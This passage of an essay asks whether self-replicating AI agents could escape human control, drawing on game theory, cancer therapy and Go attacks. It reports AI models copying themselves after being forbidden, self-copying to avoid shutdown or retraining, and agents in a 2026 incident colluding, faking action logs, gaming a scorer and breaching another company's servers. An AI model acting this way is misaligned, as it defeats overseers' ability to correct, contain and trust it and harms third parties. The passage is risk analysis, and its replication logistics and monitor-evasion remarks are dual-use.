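The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. But suppose the planner and the learner play 1,000 rounds, and the planner plays Top for the first 500. Left is the only action that gives the learner any payoff, so the learner plays Left and accumulates a total of 5. Then the planner switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so its total falls below zero within about six rounds.

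The learner's best move from here on is Middle, which would earn it 1 a round. But Middle's total from the first half is −500, and it would take the whole second half to get back to zero. Right's total is 0, so the learner plays Right and earns nothing, while the planner earns 2 a round. Over the whole game, the planner averages nearly 1 a round. The learner has almost no regret, since no single action played throughout would have earned it more than about zero. It could have earned more than 500 by playing Left and then Middle, but only if it had realized that the planner had set up the first half to exploit it.

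A planner can exploit what a learner has learned from past success, because the learner cannot consider why it succeeded so easily. Similarly, bacteria that have adapted to one drug can be vulnerable when a doctor suddenly switches to another.

One limit on people's advantage over a replicator is that they need to know its payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a family of games in which a planner must discover the right strategy while playing against a mean-based learner. The number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions. People can sometimes avoid this delay by learning outside the game. Reed's commission learned that mosquitoes transmit yellow fever through experiments on a few dozen volunteers, rather than by trial and error during an epidemic.

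Playing against several learners at once is also harder than playing against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that against two learners, the planner may get less than the Stackelberg value, although a weaker guarantee still holds.

Most importantly, the Stackelberg value may be awful. Deng and colleagues guarantee the planner what it could get by committing to its best strategy, but that doesn't help if every available strategy leads to disaster. Their theorems also concern averages over a very long game in which no single round matters much. If one side can end the contest permanently in a single round, a good long-run average does not protect the other. Even people who understood Slammer perfectly would have had only about 80 seconds to stop it.

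### The doctor moves first

Cancer treatment is probably the closest medical equivalent to the planner's problem. Kateřina Staňková and her colleagues argued in 2019 that a doctor can reason about the future and move first, while cancer cells can only adapt to treatments they have already encountered. The researchers thought that standard practice wastes both advantages. A doctor who gives the same drug until the tumour grows back has stopped planning ahead, and changes the treatment only in response to the tumour's growth.

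The alternative, adaptive therapy, limits treatment so that sensitive cells survive to compete with resistant ones for space and nutrients. Resistance usually makes cells less fit when the drug is absent, so the sensitive cells would then outcompete the resistant ones. A doctor can therefore stop treatment early, let the sensitive cells grow back and crowd out the resistant ones, and then treat again with a drug that still works.

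In *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) built a model of this competition and used it to design a small trial. The patients had advanced prostate cancer and took abiraterone, which stops the body and the tumour from making testosterone. Doctors tracked the cancer with a blood test for PSA, a protein that prostate cells release. They stopped the drug when a man's PSA had fallen to half its starting level and resumed it when his PSA returned to that starting level.

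Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) report the fullest results in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*. They compared the trial patients with men at the same hospital who had taken the drug continuously.

| | Adaptive treatment | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until scans showed the cancer progressing | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
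| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
| Still cycling without progression | 4 | 0 |

The adaptive group also spent 46% of its time off the drug. These are enormous differences for a change that requires no new medicine.

But the men were not randomly assigned to their groups. The researchers later searched the hospital's records for the comparison group, 16 men who met the entry requirements but had chosen standard treatment. Men who volunteer for an experimental schedule with frequent tests may be healthier or better supported than men who don't. The report gives p < 0.001 for the difference in survival, but its confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 0.20 to 0.83, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. That is still decent evidence that survival differed, but it doesn't show that the experimental schedule caused the difference.

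After the first results, from 11 patients, Mistry complained in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (2021) that the researchers had not compared the groups on known predictors of survival, such as the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. He concluded that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomized trial was done. In their *Response to Mistry* (2021), Zhang and colleagues called his questions legitimate and agreed that their controls were imperfect. They showed that the groups were similar in PSA, tumour grade and where the cancer had spread. They could not compare enzyme levels because doctors had not routinely measured them in the comparison group. They had planned a randomized trial, but doctors began giving abiraterone earlier in the disease, so the treatment they wanted to test was no longer standard.

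*Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* notes that trials of an earlier, superficially similar approach, intermittent hormone treatment on a fixed schedule, found little or no difference in how patients fared. Zhang and colleagues think the timing of the breaks was the problem. In one large trial, men had eight months of continuous treatment before their first break, and by then, according to the model, few sensitive cells were left to hold back the resistant ones. On this account, the breaks only help if the doctor times them by the state of the tumour. That is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues favour the model and offered this explanation after the results were known.

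The same model suggests that the researchers' own trial overtreated most patients, since the drug often continued for weeks after PSA had fallen far enough. In simulations, stopping the drug after PSA fell by only 20% worked better. ANZadapt, a randomized trial comparing adaptive with continuous dosing, should show whether the adaptive approach works. Its planned enrollment is 168 patients at 19 sites, according to *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer*.

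Triple therapy for HIV suppresses the virus as hard as possible, while adaptive therapy for cancer deliberately leaves some drug-sensitive cells alive. The better approach depends mainly on whether anything can survive the strongest treatment. If nothing can, the treatment should be as strong as possible. If resistant cells are already present, the strongest treatment kills the cells that compete with them. Defenders against a software replicator could copy the cancer strategy only if the replicator's variants competed for something scarce, and they would have to be confident enough in their understanding of it to leave some copies running on purpose.

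### The Go programs

The best evidence against the planner comes from Go. KataGo, a program that plans many moves ahead, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to develop a program that could beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

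The attacker, which an ordinary amateur could beat, won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not recognize the danger until too late. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained on, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. So an optimizer with no concept of winning beat an opponent that was much better at planning.

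This case is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the attacker was the one with an accurate model of its opponent. During training, the researchers let it use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo plans as if its opponent will play the way it would. The attacker did not, so KataGo's planning failed against an opponent with a narrow but accurate model. Bonaparte's planners similarly misjudged how their opponent would act.

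KataGo's network was also fixed during the attacker's training, so it did not learn from its losses and kept making the same kind of blunder. The attacker, meanwhile, could lose any number of games without consequence. A human champion who lost a large group this way would be suspicious the next time. People fighting a replicator are more like the champion, provided they find out how they lost.

Attempts to repair the Go programs suggest that a defender can keep learning and still be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three repairs, including one in which the defender and attacker took turns training against each other. The repairs stopped some of the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same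 ring.

Part of the explanation is that the attacker moved last. In each test, the defender had finished training, and a new attacker could practise against it for as long as necessary. If finding a new attack takes thirty days and the defender changes every ten, the defender will have changed before the attack is ready. But that protects the defender only if the changes remove the weakness, and in Go they usually didn't.

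The same pattern appears with language models. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences against attempts to make a model misbehave. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, partly with automated search and reinforcement learning, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The attackers chose their targets and knew how each defence worked, so the results are evidence of what search can do when people direct it.

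In an early 2026 study, researchers at Sakana AI and MIT had a language model evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat all the earlier ones, so the opposition kept changing. Over many rounds, the programs also got better at beating human-written programs they had not faced during their evolution. The changing opposition therefore did not stall the process, and may have made the evolved programs more general. However, nobody rewrote the human-written programs after they lost.

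## Does a process that keeps winning become strategically aware?

The Sakana AI and MIT programs may have become more general because their opponents kept changing. If those opponents were people, selection might eventually favour variants that can predict what people will do next. The process would then have produced strategic awareness before it won, and power-seeking without strategic awareness would be only a stage.

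Human evolution is the usual example. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who points out that natural selection favoured reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced organisms that plan. Carlsmith thinks something similar could happen in AI training. Developers might optimize a system for a task that doesn't look like planning, such as predicting text, and end up with one that plans using a broad model of the world, and they might not be able to tell that it does. He considers this more likely the more useful such planning is, but he gives more weight to the simpler possibility that people will build planners on purpose.

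Evolution is weaker evidence than it seems that continued winning leads to strategic awareness. It took nearly four billion years and, as far as anyone knows, produced only one kind of animal that can plan with an understanding of power. Our existence can't show how often that happens, because we could only ask the question if it had happened at least once. Bacterial lineages have survived as long as ours without brains.

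### When prediction pays

The argument is stronger as a claim about losses. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe two ways a cow keeps its blood warm. A centre in its brain triggers extra heat only after the blood has begun to cool. Nerves in the skin do better because they detect icy air and trigger extra heat before the blood cools. Selection works like the brain centre, since it responds to a new defence only after the defence has removed some of the population.

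Predicting an opponent's changes uses up resources, so whether it helps a lineage depends on how often the opponent changes. Suppose defenders change their methods every 50 generations, and each change cuts an ordinary lineage to a thousandth of its size before an adapted variant takes over. A second lineage predicts the changes and avoids these losses, but the resources it spends on prediction leave its members with 10% fewer offspring in every generation. Over 50 generations, this makes the second lineage about 190 times smaller than it would otherwise be, so it ends up about five times ahead of the ordinary one. If the defenders change their methods only every 100 generations, the reduction is about 38,000-fold, and the ordinary lineage ends up well ahead. The two lineages do equally well when the changes are about 66 generations apart.

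The faster people adapt, the more their opponent gains by predicting them. But a good predictor can evolve only if a crude one already helps a little. A single-celled opponent also has no room for a brain, but a program might be able to rent a language model.

The cow also shows that anticipation doesn't require understanding. Its skin reflex works even if the cow knows nothing about the weather.

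### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby thought they had proved that the best control always requires a model. If they were right, the instability argument would be close to a mathematical fact.

In their set-up, a system can be in various states, a regulator responds with actions, and the two together determine an outcome. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and a good outcome is a hit. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

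$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is the one that makes it as small as possible.

The best regulator makes outcomes vary as little as possible. If its actions in some state led to two different outcomes, it could reduce the variation by always choosing the more common outcome. So in each state, all the actions it takes must lead to the same outcome, and it can always take the same action without doing worse. The simplest of the best regulators therefore assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators can do just as well without being models, but consider these needlessly complicated.

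Almost anything counts as a model by this definition. Someone who wants to stay dry can wear a raincoat every day without checking the weather. The outcome never varies, and the habit assigns one action to each kind of weather, so it counts as a "model" of the weather.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, complains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof also assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. He gives four conditions under which a regulator really would have to store a model:

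1. It makes the best possible decisions.
2. It receives information in two rounds, and has to remember what it needs from the first.
3. Memory is costly, so it remembers as little as possible.
4. The second round can present many different problems, so that any two different beliefs about the system would lead to different decisions in at least one of them.

A gambler looks at the sky in the morning and may write one short note. In the afternoon a stranger offers a bet on rain, at odds the gambler could not know in advance. To bet as well as possible at any odds, the gambler needs to know the probability of rain, so the note must contain that probability or something equivalent. It doesn't need to contain anything else about the sky.

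An escaped program would be in a similar position if people kept inventing defences, because it could not know which of its observations would matter later. But selection rarely produces the best possible decisions. The note also covers only beliefs about the subjects of the bets, so a program whose problems all concern scanners needs accurate beliefs about scanners but not about governments.

### What capable agents must have learned

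More recent theorems allow for agents that make mistakes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that doesn't affect the situation it is about. They assume that the agent still decides nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to its environment, when it is told what has changed but can't practise. They prove that, in almost all such tasks, an observer could reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what from the agent's decisions alone. The smaller the agent's mistakes, the more accurate the model.

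The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge who is at risk without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Bacteria that reach the same ward can adapt without this knowledge, by trial and error, though many die. The theorem applies only to something that has to respond correctly to a new situation the first time.

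A fight also differs from a diagnosis because each side's decisions change the situation. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases but did not prove it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act on their surroundings. It considers an agent that is given multi-step goals, such as reaching one place and then another, and succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would. The paper shows how to use the agent's choices to work out the odds of different outcomes in its environment.

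For example, suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with some unknown probability. It can choose the goal that the door opens at most r times in ten tries, or the goal that it opens more than r times. A perfect agent picks the more likely goal, so an observer can estimate the probability from its choices without looking inside it. If the robot picks "more" when r is 2 and "at most" when r is 3, the door must open between about 26% and 36% of the time. With a hundred tries, if the robot switches between r = 29 and r = 30, the range narrows to between about 29.6% and 30.6%.

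For an imperfect agent, let n be the greatest number of steps in its goals, and suppose it always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If something happens with probability P, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With P at 30%, n at 100 and δ at 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points. If P is one in a thousand, the error could be almost five times P. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to have learned about rare events, such as people taking an emergency measure they have hardly ever used.

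Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. So a capable agent can't avoid learning the odds by choosing at random. In a simple parallel, the surviving members of Lo and Zhao's lineages chose at random, but their habits came to match the odds.

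None of this applies to purely short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result, an observer can learn nothing about the odds from its choices. To choose between two keys, for example, such an agent only has to know which is more likely to open the door, not whether the better key works 90% or 9% of the time. Natural selection is short-sighted in a similar way, because it favours whatever leaves more offspring now.

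The theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains information about its environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan or that its model represents power. The environment also doesn't have to include people. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that different models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful.

Two other assumptions of the 2025 theorem fit poorly with a struggle against people. The theorem assumes that the odds in the environment never change, but people who adapt change them on purpose. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out extinction and permanent defeat.

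A short-sighted process can still produce far-sighted members, as evolution did, and the theorems could then apply to those members. The instability argument is therefore conditional. If winning requires individuals that can handle many long, unfamiliar tasks at the first attempt, they must have learned a good deal about their environment. If those tasks include dealing with governments and armies, they will have learned facts about power and may well use them in planning. In that case, no process would disempower people without becoming strategically aware. People could still lose, but they would have had some time to act before their opponent understood them.

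### Knowledge that no individual holds

Carlsmith himself warns against assuming that a task requires an ability just because humans use that ability to do it. He thinks such predictions about AI have a poor record, and similar reasoning might lead us to conclude that squirrels are planning for winter when they bury nuts.

Parasites can solve harder problems than squirrels do. The lancet liver fluke, a flatworm, has to get from an ant into a grazing animal. On cool evenings, infected ants climb blades of grass and hold on with their jaws, where a sheep may swallow them along with the grass. If the sun gets hot the next day, they climb down. The fluke has no concept of a sheep, but its ancestors left more offspring when the ants they infected behaved this way.

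*Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite, can lie dormant in a patient's liver. Tropical strains usually reappear within weeks, since mosquitoes can carry them all year. Some strains from places with cold winters wait eight months or more, by which time the mosquitoes are back. The length of the delay roughly fits the local seasons, though no individual parasite understands them.

Describing the strain as having a model of the seasons is not evidence that it is strategically aware. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, although the models they use to study it are much simpler. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows when such descriptions are consistent. If a system keeps itself or its surroundings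 within acceptable limits, an observer can always describe it as having beliefs that it updates, but the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer could attribute different ones. Strategic awareness would have to show in what the system does when circumstances change. The ants would keep climbing the grass even if farmers started bringing their sheep in before evening.

Stored knowledge sometimes works against an opponent's new move, because the process may have encountered that move before. Penicillin was a new medicine in the 1940s, but it comes from a mould, and some bacteria already had genes that protected them from it.

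When the move really is new, selection has to learn from deaths, and there is a limit to how much each round of deaths can teach. If a share q of the population survives a round, that round can add at most

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

bits of information about what works, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Killing half the population teaches at most one bit, and killing 99.9% teaches about ten. Suppose the defenders pick one of a million equally likely settings, and only a program that matches it survives. Finding the match takes about 20 bits, so the lineage must lose all but one in a million of its copies, unless a partial match helps and it can learn in stages. A program that could read the defenders' emails might learn the setting without losing a single copy.

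The peppered moth shows how slowly a population can adapt through the deaths of its members. Soot darkened the trees around English factory towns, making pale moths easy for birds to see. Collectors recorded a dark moth in Manchester in 1848, and about fifty years later nearly all the moths there were dark. Cleaner air later reversed the change, again over decades.

Such knowledge can be enough to cause an outbreak, or to survive a sustained response from people who keep using similar methods. It is poorly suited to disempowering people, who would probably try methods that none of the replicator's ancestors had encountered. The replicator would then need enough copies to survive the losses from each new method, or it would have to do its damage before people tried one. It could also win if people ran out of new methods.

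### Agents that already know about people

Selection might also act on agents built from language models, which already contain a lot of information about people. Carlsmith remarks that training on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation. He adds that a sophisticated system might infer something strategically important from facts that seemed harmless to the people who supplied them. Selection would then only have to favour agents that plan with the model of power they already have.

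Strategic awareness could spread quickly. Suppose one agent in a thousand considers its overseers when it plans, and such agents leave 20% more copies per generation. They would make up half the population after about 38 generations, or a little over three days if the agents copied themselves every two hours. These numbers are invented, and the habit would have to be heritable, for example through a prompt or memory file that the copies share. It would also have to help agents leave more copies. If the defenders read the agents' reasoning and deleted any that mentioned overseers, selection would favour agents that don't think about overseers, or that do so without writing it down.

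A group of agents might also be strategically aware even if none of its members is. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together the systems are a strategic planner, even if none of them is one individually. People designed this group deliberately, but Carlsmith thinks interacting systems could also produce planning that nobody designed. Testing the systems one at a time might not reveal the group's strategic awareness.

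If blind selection produced strategically aware agents, their origin would matter much less than their abilities, and defenders would lose the advantage of facing an opponent that learns only from its losses. Defenders might be able to tell which kind of opponent they face by introducing a countermeasure without warning. If nearly all the copies fail and the population recovers over many generations, it is probably adapting through selection. If most copies avoid the countermeasure the first time they meet it, either the countermeasure resembles something their ancestors survived or the agents are predicting what people will do.

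## What self-replicating and runaway AI agents have shown so far

Nobody has reported a population of escaped AI agents, so nobody has had to try a surprise countermeasure against one. Researchers have tested whether agents can copy themselves, but with almost no opposition. In July 2026, several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. They faced human opponents but did not copy themselves.

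### Copying on request

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it run commands. To copy itself, it has to move the model's weights and the program to a second computer powerful enough to run the model, then start the copy there. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 such systems, ten times each. They told each system to replicate itself, gave it login details for getting a second machine, and left it alone for up to two hours. They also left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the system had to notice what was missing.

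Eleven of the 32 systems produced a working copy of themselves at least once, and the best did so in seven of ten trials. An earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported that one model succeeded in five of ten trials and another in nine. A system that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten trials about one time in nine, so some of the other 21 systems could probably replicate too.

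In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by withholding the login details, so the agents had to break in first. The table gives some of their results, excluding runs in which the model refused to try.

| Model | What it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
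| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |

Anyone can download the Qwen models, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of theirs private, so Claude and GPT had to install Qwen instead of copying themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 was by far the best at this, but the models it installed would have had Qwen's abilities, not its own. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and it succeeded in only 7% of all its runs if refusals count as failures.

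The researchers then set up a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the smaller Qwen model one instruction on the first machine. It copied itself to the second, and each new copy did the same on the next machine until the model reached the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. In the race model, a program that doubled every 54 minutes would go from one copy to a million in about 18 hours.

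It would run out of suitable computers long before that. The copies need servers with powerful graphics processors, and only a small share of servers on the internet have them so far. The test also supplied each target's name, and each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Suppose a copy goes unnoticed for ten days, the cited median time for companies to detect an intrusion, and one in three of its attacks succeeds. If it finds a suitable server every hour, it makes about 80 copies of itself. If it finds one a month, it makes about a ninth of a copy on average, so the population dies out.

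Each copy of the larger Qwen model also takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Moving that much data and running the processors hard both leave traces, though these might not stand out at an AI company, where both are routine.

### Copying when nobody asks

Whether an agent would copy itself without being told to depends on its inclinations as well as its abilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models control of an online service that was getting too many requests. An agent could relieve the overload by starting more copies of its own service. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem in all ten trials and started 20 copies in total. One Qwen model also solved it every time, but started 66.

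The paper describes more than half of the agents it tested as having a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. That seems too strong for this test, because the researchers had supplied the computers and the command for making copies. Starting six or seven copies when two are enough is closer to ordinary waste of resources.

More worryingly, some agents kept copying themselves even after being forbidden to use the extra computing resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials out of ten, down from nine, but another Qwen model still did so in nine. Claude Sonnet 4, which had earlier been restrained, still did so in all ten.

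A threat of shutdown can also prompt an agent to copy itself. Pan and colleagues observed an agent that, while working on an unrelated task, noticed that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere before they could. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) included persistent threats of termination in the self-replication tests for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report that covers 13 newer models.

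The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found a large rise in models' ability to self-replicate but no spontaneous attempts to do so. According to Air and colleagues, its measure of this ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Such figures depend heavily on the scoring. In a set of tests called RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 types of task. A model with about a 7% chance of success per attempt can meet that standard, but an escaped agent might not get ten attempts.

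Training can also change how inclined a model is to copy its own weights. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

### Copies that cannot improve

These tests show that a language model can copy itself, but not that selection can act on the copies. In the four-country chain, every copy had the same weights and passed on the same instruction. The copies stored their files in different places and started up in different ways, but each agent made those choices afresh, so the differences were not inherited. Because the weights were identical, a filter that recognized them would have caught every copy, just as a filter for Code Red's code would have caught every copy of that worm.

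The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The targets differed, so the falling rates don't prove that the copies got worse, but nothing in the set-up could have made them better. The chain had three of the five features Rana and Singh ask about, namely copying, inheritance and access to other machines. But nothing altered the inherited parts, and the copies didn't compete with one another, because the researchers chose the targets and stopped the run.

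Adding variation would not be hard, since an agent could edit the instruction before passing it on. But a population of a few dozen agents has few chances to produce a useful edit, and nobody has yet reported a large population.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the required way. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

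The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from the same internal server and discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that had little budget left to run experiments that would benefit the group but might make those agents fail their own tasks.

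Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained this way. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, hoping to find files that would show them how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not checking their actions in this way, so the agents could have got full marks by just submitting the answers.

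The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving each other messages, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26 June–4 July | Took control of the server, then overloaded it | On 27 June, staff traced an alarm to the test but advised that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaw, started afresh and resumed testing |
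| 8 July | Set up new message boards and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | Regained control of the server | OpenAI received an alarm and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public.

OpenAI's countermeasure in early July lasted about a day. The new server held none of the old messages, but the agents started a new board and found a different flaw. OpenAI says these agents had been trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the habit of looking for other agents may have been stored in the weights and survived the clearing of the server, much as HIV survives treatment in dormant cells. METR did not investigate how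 the behaviour arose, so this is only a plausible explanation.

The messages could also outlast the agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the server. The later agents were not descended from the earlier ones but gained an ability from them, much as bacteria can pick up a resistance gene from other bacteria.

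### What the agents understood

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a month later, after reading about 1,300 transcripts, METR found that the agents had recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

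The agents planned with a good understanding of computers, passwords and one another, considerably more than a worm has. They understood people much less well. Some agents faked parts of the record of their own actions, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human. They paid little attention to the record of their reasoning, which METR could read.

The agents also seem to have understood little about their opponents. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Others noticed that their passwords no longer worked, and one reported this to the board.

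These agents could probably have answered Carlsmith's two test questions for strategic awareness well, but METR's account gives little sign that such answers guided their actions. They sought access to servers to get a better score. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

METR's account warrants caution because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change. When the investigators asked a second agent to review that reading, it suggested that the first reader had perhaps been too harsh, since the other agents had approved the change.

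Still, the agents were much more resourceful than earlier tests suggested. Liu and colleagues found that models available by the end of January tended to solve hacking exercises on the first try or not at all, and rarely recovered from mistakes. In July, however, agents kept working on impossible tasks for days. The newer model was trained to persist, and hundreds of agents could share what they learned from failures.

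### What they gained, and how long people took

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and copied four private collections of code. They went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They then lost all of that access within about two days, and none of their attempted changes to Hugging Face's code went into use.

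The attack ended partly through luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main organizers. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. The attack was already fading by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and could not continue once their runs ended.

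Hugging Face took about two days to shut the agents out, which is quick for people, but a program that doubled every 54 minutes could have doubled more than fifty times in that time. OpenAI did not identify its own agents until nine days after the attack began, 23 days after the June alarm and nearly ten weeks after the first messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

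The alarm on 27 June worked, and staff traced it to the right test within the same investigation, so detection was not the main problem. But staff did not think the alarm serious enough to stop the test, and incident responders did not grasp what the messages meant. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

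### Options against a spreading population

OpenAI's clean-up was about as easy as such a job can be, because OpenAI owned the computers, the agents and the model. It stopped the test, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, cut outside connections and rebuilt the affected machines. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still in use. Nobody could take all these steps against a population of agents running on strangers' computers.

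In 2024, METR analyzed the danger of "rogue replication" by agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has since dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

The least harmful response is to patch the flaws the agents use. This prevents new infections but doesn't remove existing copies. Agents that can find new flaws may also need only a day to get around a fix, as in July. Rushed updates are dangerous too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

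Governments could also order cloud companies to disconnect suspicious customers, because the copies need processors that these companies own in large numbers. But an escaped model looks a lot like a small AI company. If a check caught all of 100 rogue copies but wrongly flagged 1% of a million honest customers, it would disconnect 10,000 honest customers. It would also miss copies on home computers, and the smaller Qwen model already fits on a powerful consumer graphics card.

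Cutting off money would work against copies that rent their computers. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues give for a suitable processor, 10,000 copies would cost between about $90 million and $175 million a year. Banks could freeze the accounts used to pay for this, though they would also freeze some innocent people's accounts. Freezing accounts would not stop copies on stolen machines, which pay no rent.

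A network shutdown that covered everyone would stop the spread almost completely, but it would not delete any copies. Each copy in the Qwen chain could run without a connection and would still be there when the network came back. A shutdown would therefore only give people time to find and remove copies, and they need the network to send out patches and talk to one another. Hospitals, shops and banks need it too. When Egypt cut off most of its internet for five days in 2011, the OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million. A worldwide shutdown today would cost vastly more, and nearly every country would have to take part.

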